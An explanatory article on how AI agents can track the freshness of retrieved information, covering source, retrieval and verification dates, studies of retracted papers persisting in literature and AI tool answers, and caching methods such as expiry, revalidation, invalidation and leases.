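# How tool-using AI agents should track and signal the freshness of retrieved information

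## What it means for retrieved information to be out of date

AI agents answer questions and carry out tasks using information they retrieve, such as web pages, database records and notes saved from earlier work. Some of that information has changed by the time an agent uses it. For example, a company has raised a price or a journal has withdrawn a paper, but the agent still has the earlier version. An outdated copy usually looks no different from a current one, and an agent that repeats it can truthfully say it looked the matter up that day. Judging whether the answer still holds requires several dates, which people easily confuse, and some understanding of the different ways a retrieved statement can go wrong.

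### Agents, tool calls and tool results

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as web search or a database, and acting on what they return. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, and it cannot open a web page by itself. A developer gives it a list of tools and the input format for each. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request containing the tool's name and its arguments, such as a search phrase. Other software runs the search and adds the data it returns, called the tool result, to the text the model is working from. The model then calls another tool or writes its answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the model decides when to call a tool and "never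 runs anything on its own".

Because the model decides when to call a tool, it may answer from its training without retrieving anything. When it does retrieve a page, it learns only what the tool result contains. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a result from that tool holds the page's address, its content and "retrieved_at", the time of retrieval to the second. The result has no separate field for when the author wrote the page or when anyone last checked it, so the model has those dates only if the page's text includes them.

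### One fact on its way to an answer

In an imaginary country, the transport minister is called Adler. On Monday at 16:00 a newspaper reporter finds Adler listed as transport minister in the government's register. At 17:00 the newspaper publishes an article on rail fares that mentions Adler as the minister. On Tuesday at 11:50 a search company's crawler (a program that downloads pages) fetches the article and adds a copy to the company's index, the stored collection it searches for results. At noon the prime minister dismisses Adler and appoints Brandt, and a clerk updates the register at once. At 15:00 a user asks an agent who the transport minister is. The agent calls its search tool, receives the copy from 11:50, and answers that, according to an article retrieved today, the minister is Adler.

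The part about retrieval is true and the answer is wrong.

The register is the authoritative source for this fact, meaning the person, body or system whose record settles it. The newspaper article is a secondary source, a page or document that repeats a claim first made elsewhere. The search tool returned a cached copy, a stored copy reused in place of a new fetch. The name went from the register to the article, the index, the tool result and finally the answer, and nobody along the way had agreed to pass on later changes. The clerk who updates the register does not know that a reporter consulted it on Monday, and the newspaper has no list of the companies that hold copies of its article.

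Commercial tools can give AI models stored copies of web pages instead of the live versions. Google's *URL context* describes a tool that Gemini models use to read pages at given addresses. The tool first tries the copy in Google's web index and fetches the live page only if the index has none. Google warns that the index may be out of date. Anthropic tells developers that its fetch tool keeps copies and may not return the latest version of a page. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) found that some services answer one user's question from a copy fetched for another, without showing the copy's age in the answer.

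### The dates that get confused

Six dates or periods matter in the story of Adler and Brandt. In the last row, we suppose that the user reads the answer and then tells the agent to invite the minister to a conference, and that the invitation goes out at 18:00.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Source date | Publication or last change of the content at its origin | Monday 17:00 |
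| Retrieval time | Fetching of the copy in use from its origin | Tuesday 11:50 |
| Verification time | Last confirmation that the content matches its authoritative source | Monday 16:00 |
| Effective period | Span of time in the world during which the fact holds | Adler's term, ending Tuesday 12:00 |
| Time of answering | Delivery of the answer to the user | Tuesday 15:00 |
| Time of acting | Carrying out of whatever depends on the answer | Tuesday 18:00 |

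The most important distinction is between retrieval time and verification time. When the crawler visited the newspaper's page at 11:50, it confirmed only that the page still contained Adler's name. Nobody had consulted the register since the reporter did on Monday, so the verification time was still Monday. If the crawler had fetched the register itself, the two times would have been the same. Verification time can also be later than retrieval time. If a tool holds a copy of the register from 11:50 and asks the government's server at 11:58 whether the page has changed, a reply of "no" moves the verification time to 11:58, while the retrieval time remains 11:50.

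Source dates are also ambiguous. A page may carry the date it was first published, the date it was last edited, or a date that changes whenever someone alters the layout. A claim on the page can be older than any of these dates. In the example, the reporter checked the name an hour before the article appeared, but for a long magazine feature the gap might be two months.

A fact's effective period does not depend on what anyone has written about it. Designers of databases that keep histories have long stored this period separately from the time the fact was recorded, because the two often differ. If the clerk had not updated the register until 14:00, then for two hours even a fresh lookup in the authoritative source would have returned Adler's name. An agent can seldom do better than the authoritative source, but that source may be out of date.

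The effective period also explains why some statements never go out of date. "Adler was transport minister on Monday" will still be true in ten years, and the old copy would have given the right name if the user had asked who was minister at 10:00 on Tuesday. "Adler is transport minister" can go out of date because "is" refers to the moment of answering.

Then there is the delay between answering and acting. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, write the age of a piece of evidence at the time of action as a sum of two gaps:

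age at action = (time of decision − verification time) + (time of action − time of decision)

In the conference invitation example, if the agent chooses the addressee when it answers at 15:00, the gap between retrieving the name and choosing the addressee is 23 hours, and the gap between choosing and sending is three hours, for a total of 26. Checking the register at 15:00 would have nearly eliminated the first gap but left the second unchanged. If the user had asked at 11:55, the agent would have given the right name but still sent the invitation to the wrong person that evening.

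### Age and staleness

An item's age is the time since it was verified, unless another starting date is given. An item is stale when it no longer matches the current content of its authoritative source. People often treat age and staleness as the same thing, but the example shows how much they can differ. The statement about Adler was still correct at 11:55 on Tuesday, when it was 19 hours and 55 minutes old, but it was stale by 12:05, when it was 20 hours and 5 minutes old. Counted from retrieval, the copy was only ten minutes old when it went stale.

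*The Age of Incorrect Information* (2019) addresses the same difficulty in status-update systems, where a monitor receives updates about a changing process. It defines the penalty for being out of date as f(t) × g(X(t), X̂(t)), where X(t) is the true state of the process and X̂(t) is the monitor's estimate of it. The function g measures the difference between them and equals zero while the estimate is right, so a correct estimate incurs no penalty however long ago the last update came. Once the estimate is wrong, f grows with the time since it was last right. In the example, f starts growing at noon on Tuesday, so at 15:00 the answer has been wrong for three hours, although it is 23 hours old.

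Staleness is the better measure of harm, but an agent cannot measure it when it would be useful. To know that its answer has been wrong for three hours, the agent would have to know of the appointment at noon, and then it would not give that answer. It can calculate age from just a clock and a recorded verification time, so it has to use age as a stand-in for staleness. How well this works depends on the fact's change rate, λ, which is how often the fact changes on average. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) contrasts stock prices, which may need fetching again within seconds or minutes, with the list of United Nations member states, for which a yearly check might do. An hour-old share price has probably changed, but a list of member states from last spring is probably still right, so an agent would gain nothing by discarding it for its age.

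The opposite mistake is to trust a page because it is new. Suppose a blogger reads Monday's article and on Wednesday publishes a post about rail fares that calls Adler the minister. The post's source date is later than Brandt's appointment, so an agent that ranks pages by date will put it above the government's announcement from Tuesday. If the agent fetches the post live on Wednesday afternoon, the retrieval time will be recent too. Only the verification time reveals the problem, because the blogger checked nothing and the last person to consult the register was the reporter, on Monday at 16:00. If twenty blogs had copied the article, an agent that treated them as twenty confirmations would be counting the reporter's one check twenty times.

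### Three kinds of failure

A retrieved statement may be wrong because the world changed, because the source was in error and its publisher has since corrected or withdrawn it, or because the copy lagged behind its source. The cause matters because fetching the page again helps only in some cases.

The answer about Adler was wrong because the world changed after the article was published. The article was accurate that day, and newspapers do not usually update old articles when a minister loses office. If the agent had fetched the article live at 15:00 instead of using the cached copy, it would have received the same sentence, so it needed a different source.

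A correction is different because it doesn't require any change in the world. Suppose the article also gave the price of a monthly rail pass as 90 when it had been 60 all along, and the newspaper corrected the figure on Tuesday at 13:00. The price of 90 had no effective period, since it was never true. The most serious form of correction is a retraction, a formal notice that a published paper's findings should no longer be relied on. A retraction removes the reason for believing a finding, even though nothing in the natural world has changed. A live fetch of the journal's page for the paper will normally bring up the notice, but retracted findings also remain in reviews, news stories and stored copies that lack it.

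In the remaining case, the publisher has already corrected the page, but the agent reads an earlier version. Suppose the agent's search tool holds a copy of the government's register, fetched at 11:50, instead of the newspaper article. At 15:00 the live register lists Brandt but the copy still lists Adler, and fetching the register again fully corrects the error. Systems that store copies try to limit this lag with a time to live (TTL), the period for which they may treat a copy as fresh without checking it again, and with revalidation, which means checking with the source whether the page has changed since it was copied.

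Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return* describes what appears to be a case of this last failure. A developer asked Claude about a size limit in the workplace chat service Slack. Claude answered that the limit was 101 rows and 10,000 characters and linked to the correct page of Slack's documentation, but the live page listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The developer changed the model several times and had it investigate again, but got the old figures each time. The developer infers that the fetch tool was serving a stored copy, which fits Anthropic's own description of the tool and would explain the repeated failures. Checking only that Claude had cited the right page would not have revealed the error.

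More than one of these failures can affect the same answer. A blog may repeat a figure that a newspaper has since corrected, and the agent may be reading last week's copy of the blog. Fetching the blog again would then give the agent the current page, but the figure would still be wrong.

### Why live search does not cure outdated training data

The model brings old information of its own, because its training data end before its release. Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives a release date of September 1, 2026 and training data up to June. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's standing instructions for another model, puts the end of reliable knowledge at May 2026. It gives current officeholders as an example of what may be outdated and tells the model to direct users to web search for them. The instructions for an earlier model, Claude 4.6, stated that Donald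 Trump was the president of the United States, and the programmer Simon Willison explains that without this statement the model would deny the fact.

A model trained on texts that call Adler the minister has no internal signal that this changed on Tuesday, so it may not search. If it does search, it may include Adler's name in the query and so retrieve pages about Adler. The tool may also return a cached copy from before noon. Even when the page is current, the model still has to use it over what it learned in training. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes an agent that could judge search results irrelevant and fall back on its own knowledge. This is sensible when the results are poor, but when they are merely newer than the training data, it can lead the agent to answer with the old name.

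## How retracted findings keep circulating, in the literature and in AI answers

Retracted research is the best-documented case of information that stays in use after its publisher withdraws it. A retraction has a date and a public notice, and citations show which later documents relied on the paper, so researchers can count how often a withdrawn finding reappears and how often anyone mentions the withdrawal. They have done this for journal articles, medical guidelines and Wikipedia, and more recently for AI models and search tools.

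### How a finding outlives its retraction

Suppose a journal publishes a trial in which a new drug reduced nausea after surgery. Other researchers cite the trial, and some of them write a systematic review, which surveys all the studies on a question. They copy the trial's figures into the review's meta-analysis, a calculation that combines the results of several trials into one estimate. A medical society then cites the review in a treatment guideline, and a health website summarises the guideline.

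Four years later the journal learns that the trial's authors made up their data, and it retracts the paper. It publishes a notice, marks the paper's web page and usually puts the word "retracted" in front of the title. The documents that used the result don't change, because a citation only points from a newer document to an older one and doesn't send updates back. Some caching systems can tell every holder of a copy to stop using it, but scholarly publishing has no equivalent. The journal could look up which papers cite the trial, but it can't edit them. It would also miss the guideline and the website, which cite the review and may never mention the trial. Even the review is hard to correct, because someone has to recalculate its average without the trial's figures.

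Copies of the paper itself can lack the retraction notice too. Researchers often post their papers on other sites, and MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) lists these scattered copies among the complications for AI tools. The librarian Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, notes that AI tools can also miss retractions of papers that users upload as PDFs. A PDF downloaded before the retraction doesn't show that the journal has withdrawn the paper.

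Papers can also repeat information from a retracted paper without citing it. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, describe an earlier case study that followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations. After the retraction, 35 papers described its methods or results, and 161 further papers cited those 35. Among the 161 were 23 that relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. A program that compared the reference lists of those 23 papers with a list of retractions would not have caught the problem.

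### Later papers seldom mention the retraction

Hsiao and Schneider studied the 7,813 retracted papers that PubMed, a large index of biomedical literature, listed in August 2020. They found 48,134 passages citing these papers in the text of about two million open-access articles. Of these passages, 13,252 were in articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, so most authors had time to learn of it. The researchers searched each passage and the five sentences on either side for words such as "retract" and "withdraw", and checked whether the article cited the retraction notice. They then read the matches to discard false ones, such as "withdrawal symptoms". Only 722 of the 13,252 passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

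A search of this kind may miss acknowledgements phrased in unusual words, but smaller studies of ordinary retracted papers mostly found similar rates. Well-publicized retractions are acknowledged much more often. Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism is probably the best-known retraction in medicine, and 72% of the citations to it between 2011 and 2018 acknowledged the retraction. If a retracted paper never made the news, an agent that reads a later article citing it instead of the original will usually find the claim without a warning.

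It is less clear whether retraction reduces the number of citations. One study in Hsiao and Schneider's survey found that 240 of 250 biomedical papers received fewer citations after retraction than before, but papers tend to attract fewer citations as they age. Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland compared papers with and without notices by the same author, the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. Of Asemi's 172 papers on clinical trials, according to The Scientist, journals had retracted 23, attached an expression of concern (a warning that a paper may be unreliable) to 38 and some other notice to 41, and left 70 unmarked. The notices did not change citation rates, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026). The study covered only one researcher's papers, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

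### Reviews and guidelines

Using a retracted paper's data in a calculation can change the answer, whereas citing the paper in passing may do little harm. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in medicine. They took 1,330 retracted randomised trials from the Retraction Watch database and searched the papers that cited them. Reviewers had included 312 of the trials in meta-analyses across 847 systematic reviews. For each meta-analysis, Xu and colleagues first reproduced the published result from the same data with the same method, then removed the retracted trials and recalculated.

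The researchers could fully reproduce 3,902 meta-analyses. In 8.4% of them, removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the effect, so a treatment that had looked better than the alternative now looked worse, or vice versa. Statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. About four-fifths kept both their direction and their significance. These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, which are a small part of all meta-analyses. Removing sound trials would also have caused some of these changes, because less data gives a less certain estimate. Meta-analyses of few trials were the most easily changed.

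A 2006 review compared two anti-nausea drugs, droperidol and granisetron. Across 19 trials, nausea was 36% more likely with droperidol. Journals have retracted 16 of those trials, and the remaining three show no clear difference. The review also combined eight trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness. Journals have retracted all eight, which leaves the review with no evidence on that question. A 2014 guideline from the Society for Ambulatory Anaesthesia cites the review and calls the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established", partly because of "valid meta-analyses".

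Xu and colleagues found 157 guidelines and similar documents that used evidence from the 68 reviews whose conclusions had changed most. This does not mean that all 157 made wrong recommendations. The 2014 guideline, for example, did not use the comparison between droperidol and granisetron.

For agent designers, the most useful part of the study is the dates of the reviews. Only 38.3% of the reviews appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials, so those reviewers could have found the notice. The other 61.7% came out before any of their trials had been retracted, and checking every trial on the day of publication would have found nothing. In a smaller study of 50 reviews in leading general medical journals, which the French research centre CRESS summarises, 74% were published before the retraction. Half of the trials in Xu and colleagues' sample had been in the literature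 for more than 21 months when they were retracted. A reviewer who relied on such a trial in its first year did nothing wrong, but the review needed another check later, and most of the affected reviews were never corrected.

### Wikipedia

Citations of retracted papers can go uncorrected on Wikipedia for years, even though editors can change an article at any time. *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used revision histories to follow 1,181 such citations in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. The remaining 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start. The problematic citations persisted for a median of 3.68 years before an editor removed them or added a visible warning.

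Unlike journals, Wikipedia has a program, RetractionBot, that looks for citations of retracted papers and flags them in the article's reference list. Editors tended to correct the flagged citations sooner. But many readers never look at the references, and a person still has to decide whether to remove the sentence that cites the paper. Editors took longer to correct citations of papers with many academic citations, perhaps because they hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

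By October 2024, English Wikipedia articles with uncorrected citations of retracted papers had received over 250 million page views, although many visitors probably did not read the affected passage. Search engines and AI developers also use Wikipedia as a source, so an error there can reach people who never visit the site.

### Models that answer without looking anything up

The first tests of AI models concern what a model has learned about retractions from its training data. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 217 papers. Most had been retracted, and the rest had been corrected or were under serious criticism. All had received heavy coverage in news and social media, so there was a good chance that the model's training data covered the problems. The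 researchers gave the model each paper's title and abstract 30 times, each time asking it to grade the research on the four-star scale of Britain's national research assessment. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers had an average grade between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

The researchers did not ask the model directly about retraction "because that's not what a user would do", as Thelwall explains in Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. In a second test, they asked it ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true. About two-thirds of the answers described the claim as at least partly true or consistent with research, and 1.1% called it false. One of the claims was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The species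 was based on a single forged fossil, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The model was more careful about some prominent health topics. For example, it never endorsed any of three claims about COVID-19 without qualification.

The model's October 2023 training cutoff explains little, because only eight of the 217 papers first attracted serious concerns after that date.

The model may have had information about the retractions but left it out of its answers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three models that anyone can download and run offline whether 161 well-known papers had been retracted. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly classified most of them as not retracted, with rates of 82% for OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, 84% for Google's Gemma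 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 70B. When a model did report a retraction, the detailed reasons it gave were usually wrong.

However, the models had learned something about which papers were retracted, because all three recognised the same 14 retractions, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. In a comparison set of 34,070 unretracted papers, they also made only 55 false claims of retraction when given the full text, an error rate of 0.11%. Some of these claims included an invented retraction notice, with a journal, a volume number and an account of the supposed plagiarism.

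In another test, chatbots wrongly labelled valid papers as retracted far more often. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, who has the most retractions in Retraction Watch's ranking. Another 50 were valid papers by Boldt, and the other 32 were by different researchers named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, and about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts.

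The difference between the two studies probably comes from Boldt's name. Thelwall gave the models no author names, whereas Metze's list contained little besides titles and Boldt's name, which often appears in texts about retraction. A chatbot that guessed from the name would make most of its errors on Boldt's own valid work and some on his namesakes' papers, as happened in Metze's study.

Even the lower rate would make such a check useless in practice. Suppose a reference list has 200 papers, two of which have been retracted. A chatbot that finds half of the retractions and mislabels 4.5% of the valid papers as retracted would report one real retraction and about nine false ones. The answers also changed over time. When Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some now described papers as "worth double-checking", so the user would still have to check them.

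### Tools that search

A tool that retrieves documents could do better, because the retraction notice is usually on the journal's page. Results so far are mixed and depend on how the researcher worded the question.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 about 93 retracted papers on stem cells. Each question described a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it. The correct answer was therefore the retracted paper, and the researchers tested whether the model added a warning. ChatGPT used a retracted paper in 74 answers and warned in a little over 60% of those. Grok used one in 69 answers and warned in 32 of those. DeepSeek used one only once, without a warning, but invented references in 82 answers. None of the three labelled any of 20 valid papers as retracted.

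An ordinary question about a topic is a harder test, because it doesn't point to a particular study. Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher who also worked on the stem cell study, and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review, the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues, describing the same study in a later paper, reported that the answers to more than 70% of prompts included retracted work without acknowledging the retraction. The two accounts can't both be right, so neither figure is a good basis for a conclusion.

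In June 2025 MIT Technology Review tested four tools advertised for research with questions based on the same 21 papers. Elicit referred to five of the retracted papers, the web search service Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18. None of the four mentioned a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five. The comparison was small, and other parts of the product may have changed between the tests, but it is still the most direct evidence that a tool improves when its operator supplies each paper's retraction status.

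The broadest comparison, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026), tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each article, the researchers requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article itself, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. They asked each of these five questions twice. An answer that called the article "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

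| Tool and version | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Articles that appeared without a warning in answers about the topic (of 15) | Answers whose rating changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity, July 2025 | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 | 11% |
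| Consensus, July 2025 | 0 | 6 | 25% |
| ScienceOS, July 2025 | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| SciSpace 1.5.1 | 0 | 8 | 9% |

The three tools sold specifically for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several such tools answer from their own databases, which their operators do not regularly update with new retractions. The version of Consensus they list is from July, so its figures probably do not reflect the improvement in August. They note in their preprint that OpenEvidence, a separate tool for health professionals, handled two of 13 articles entirely correctly.

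The third column matters most to ordinary users, who ask about a topic and don't suspect any particular paper. It may somewhat overstate how well the tools did, because a tool passed if the retracted article did not appear in its answer, even when it had failed to find the article. With only 15 articles, a difference of two or three between tools could also be due to chance.

Research agents that run many searches before writing a report have had less testing. Tay tried several of them, including the "Deep Research" modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity, on a 2020 paper about mentoring in science that the journal has since retracted. When Tay simply turned the paper's title into a question, the tools retrieved and summarised the paper. This informal trial used a single well-publicised paper, so it provides little evidence of how often such agents repeat retracted work.

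All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced nearly all of them. There seem to be no comparable results for the models of late 2026. Newer models may well search more often and read the journal's page more carefully, so it would be wrong to apply these error rates to current products. Gaps in the databases would still affect better models, because an old copy of a paper without the notice gives no sign of the retraction, and the model has to look up the status separately.

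### When the notice is in the text

Accidental inclusions in several of these studies suggest that models are more likely to take a retraction into account when the text they are given states it. Two of the papers that Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues collected had a retraction notice in place of the abstract. GPT-4o mini gave these two average grades of 1.01 and 1.13 stars, far below nearly everything else. The comparison is imperfect, since a notice also contains no research to grade. In the 2026 study, three papers in the comparison set turned out to be retracted, and each had "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the three models identified these correctly in eight of nine cases, although they had missed more than 80% of the famous retractions.

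The models' explanations fit the same pattern. When they denied that a paper had been retracted, they often wrote that nothing in the title or abstract indicated it. They were looking for a retraction notice in text that the researchers had supplied without one.

This suggests that a developer should attach a paper's status to the tool result rather than rely on what the model learned in training. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) makes a similar argument about "AI scientist" systems, which search the literature, propose hypotheses and write papers, and proposes scoring them on whether they take account of retractions. Chauhan argues that retractions, though rare, are concentrated in contested topics, where people are likely to want a summary of the evidence, so an agent may meet them more often than their overall rarity suggests. If an AI system writes a paper that repeats a withdrawn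 finding, later systems may also retrieve that paper and treat it as new support. *Dead Science Walking* is a position paper and does not claim that existing systems have already caused all of these problems.

### How far the comparison with other facts goes

Most of what agents retrieve is not research, and most of it goes out of date without any announcement. When Brandt replaced Adler in the government's register, nobody attached a notice to Monday's newspaper article. A retraction is unusually easy to trace because it identifies one document, has a date, and appears in public registries that a program can query. People and AI tools still often miss retractions, so they will probably miss many unannounced changes too.

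The percentages do not carry over to ordinary facts. Retracted papers are in one respect harder to handle. When a shop raises a price, it overwrites the old one, so an agent that fetches the shop's page gets the right figure without having to notice the change. A journal normally leaves the retracted article online, with the same data and the same confident conclusions, and the reader has to see the notice and understand it. Publishers also use various labels, such as "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern", and may apply each for different reasons.

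A retraction also calls for a different response from a change such as a minister leaving office, because it doesn't provide a new finding to replace the old one. An agent that learns of a retraction should stop using the paper as support, but it has no grounds for asserting the opposite. The retracted finding may even be true. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication or ethical breaches, and in those cases the data may be sound. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations when they chose their 61 claims. A paper's status can also change again after retraction. Among the papers the same researchers examined, 26 had been retracted and then replaced or republished, and one had been reinstated.

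Two lessons from retracted trials do apply to other retrieved information. First, repeating a claim does not confirm it. A review that cites a withdrawn trial does not confirm the trial's result, just as the later blog post naming Adler confirmed nothing. Second, checking a document's sources cannot catch changes made after the check. Some medical reviews were published before the trials they cited were retracted, and an agent's saved summary of current prices can become outdated in the same way.

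Prices and officeholders differ most clearly from research papers in that nobody issues a notice when they change. The absence of a notice therefore offers no reassurance about them, and an agent can find out about a change only by consulting the current record again. For a research paper, the absence of a notice offers some reassurance, though less than one might hope. Ivan Oransky, the cofounder of Retraction Watch, does not describe its database as comprehensive. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, warns that retractions can take years and reveal only a small part of the flawed evidence. In 2020 a journal retracted a paper that had been in print for 45 years. Other findings lose their support without any retraction. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, which a large replication across many laboratories failed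 to confirm.

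## How caching systems decide whether a stored copy can still be used

Facts can change without notice to those holding copies of them, a problem engineers faced long before AI agents existed. Browsers, file systems and the servers between users and websites keep caches, which are stores of copies held close to users, because fetching everything from its source each time would be slow and would overload popular sources. Engineers have three basic methods for deciding whether a copy is still usable: expiry, revalidation and invalidation. Many systems combine them.

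### Expiry, revalidation and invalidation

Suppose a cache fetches the government's register at 11:50 on Tuesday, ten minutes before the clerk replaces Adler's name with Brandt's. With expiry, the cache gives the copy a time to live (TTL) of one hour and reuses it without checking until 12:50, so it supplies the wrong name for 50 minutes. With revalidation on every use, the cache checks with the register's server before each reuse to see whether the page has changed, so it picks up Brandt's name at the first request after noon. With invalidation, the register's server keeps a list of every cache that holds a copy and at noon sends each one a message to stop using it.

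| | Expiry after a TTL | Revalidation on every use | Invalidation by the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder stores with the copy | An expiry time | An identifier or date for the version | A mark showing whether the copy is valid |
| What the source stores | Nothing | The identifier or date of the current version | A list of everyone with a copy |
| Longest use of an outdated copy | The TTL | The moment the reply takes to arrive | The moment the message takes, if it arrives |
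| Cost | Up to one fetch per TTL | One exchange per use | One message to each holder per change |
| Effect of a lost message | A failed fetch, which the holder notices | A missing reply, which the holder notices | None that the holder can see, so the outdated copy stays in use |

Expiry is the most common method because it needs only a timer at the cache and almost no cooperation from the source. Its weakness is that short TTLs put a heavy load on the source. Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications*, show that this load grows in proportion to 1/T, where T is the TTL. If a cache refetches an item whenever its TTL runs out, cutting the TTL from an hour to a second multiplies the fetches by 3,600, and nearly all of them return the same content. Developers who need data only seconds old, such as lists of who may open a file, often don't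 cache it at all.

Invalidation adds no overhead while an item stays unchanged. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, with nine reads for every change and a tight limit on staleness, it adds between a tenth and a fifth as much overhead as expiry, if an invalidation message uses no more resources than a fetch. The advantage disappears for items that change often and that hardly anyone reads. The source can also send the new content instead of an invalidation message, which saves the holder a fetch but wastes effort if nobody reads the item before it changes again.

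Among methods where the cache initiates the check, revalidating a copy before every use gives the freshest results, but each use has to wait for a reply. Cohen and Kaplan (2001), in *The Age Penalty and its Effect on Cache Performance*, examined logs from two large web caches and found that 90% of revalidation requests in one and 95% in the other confirmed that nothing had changed. Very often the wait was about as long as for a full download, so revalidation reduces data transfer more reliably than it reduces waiting time.

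The Andrew file system, which let many workstations share files, shows why designers switch between these methods. Its prototype checked with the server each time a user opened a file, and these checks overloaded the server as the system grew, so the designers switched to invalidation. If the server could not reach a workstation to notify it of a change, it let the change go ahead, and the workstation might keep using an outdated file with no sign that anything was wrong. To limit this risk, workstations also contacted the server every ten minutes.

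### Leases

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, combined expiry with invalidation so that a lost message could not leave an outdated copy in use. A lease commits the server, for a limited time, to getting the holder's approval before changing an item. For example, a workstation that fetches a program file with a ten-second lease can reuse the file during that time without contacting the server. After ten seconds it has to renew the lease, and it receives the new version if the file has changed. If someone wants to install a new version during the ten seconds, the server first requests approval from every leaseholder, and each workstation that approves discards its copy. If a workstation does not respond, the server waits for its lease to expire before making the change.

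A lost message therefore delays the change by a few seconds and never produces a wrong read. A crash is also harmless if the restarted server waits out the longest lease it had granted before it accepts any changes. The scheme does depend on clocks. A holder has to stop using its copy before the server considers the lease over, so the usable time is shorter than the time granted:

usable term = max(0, granted term − delivery time of the lease − allowance for clock error)

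If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow by more than the allowance, the holder may still be using a copy that the server has already replaced. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals.

Even short leases can eliminate most of the traffic spent on keeping copies consistent. Using measurements from their own system, Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten-second leases would cut this traffic to 10% of what checking on every use required. Total server traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire. Yin, Alvisi and colleagues later adapted leases to the web in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*. In simulations, their version cut messages at the servers by 40% compared with ordinary leases.

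Under a lease, the source promises not to change the content until every holder has agreed to drop its copy or the lease has expired. A TTL is usually just an estimate of how long the content will stay the same, and the source can change it at any time. A government will not postpone a minister's appointment until every search company has dropped its copy of the register, so true leases suit systems in which one organisation controls both the data and the copies. Elsewhere, the source can send notices of changes and every copy can also have a TTL. This is weaker than a lease, but the notices bring most corrections quickly, and a copy still expires if a notice goes missing.

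### The rules for web pages

The web relies mainly on expiry and revalidation. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, in *HTTP Caching*, set out the rules in a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. HTTP is the protocol by which browsers and other programs request pages from servers. Each response begins with headers, lines of information about the content that follows. At 11:50 the register's server might send these:

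```
Date: Tue, 06 Oct 2026 11:50:00 GMT
Cache-Control: max-age=3600
ETag: "v412"
Last-Modified: Mon, 02 Mar 2026 09:00:00 GMT
```

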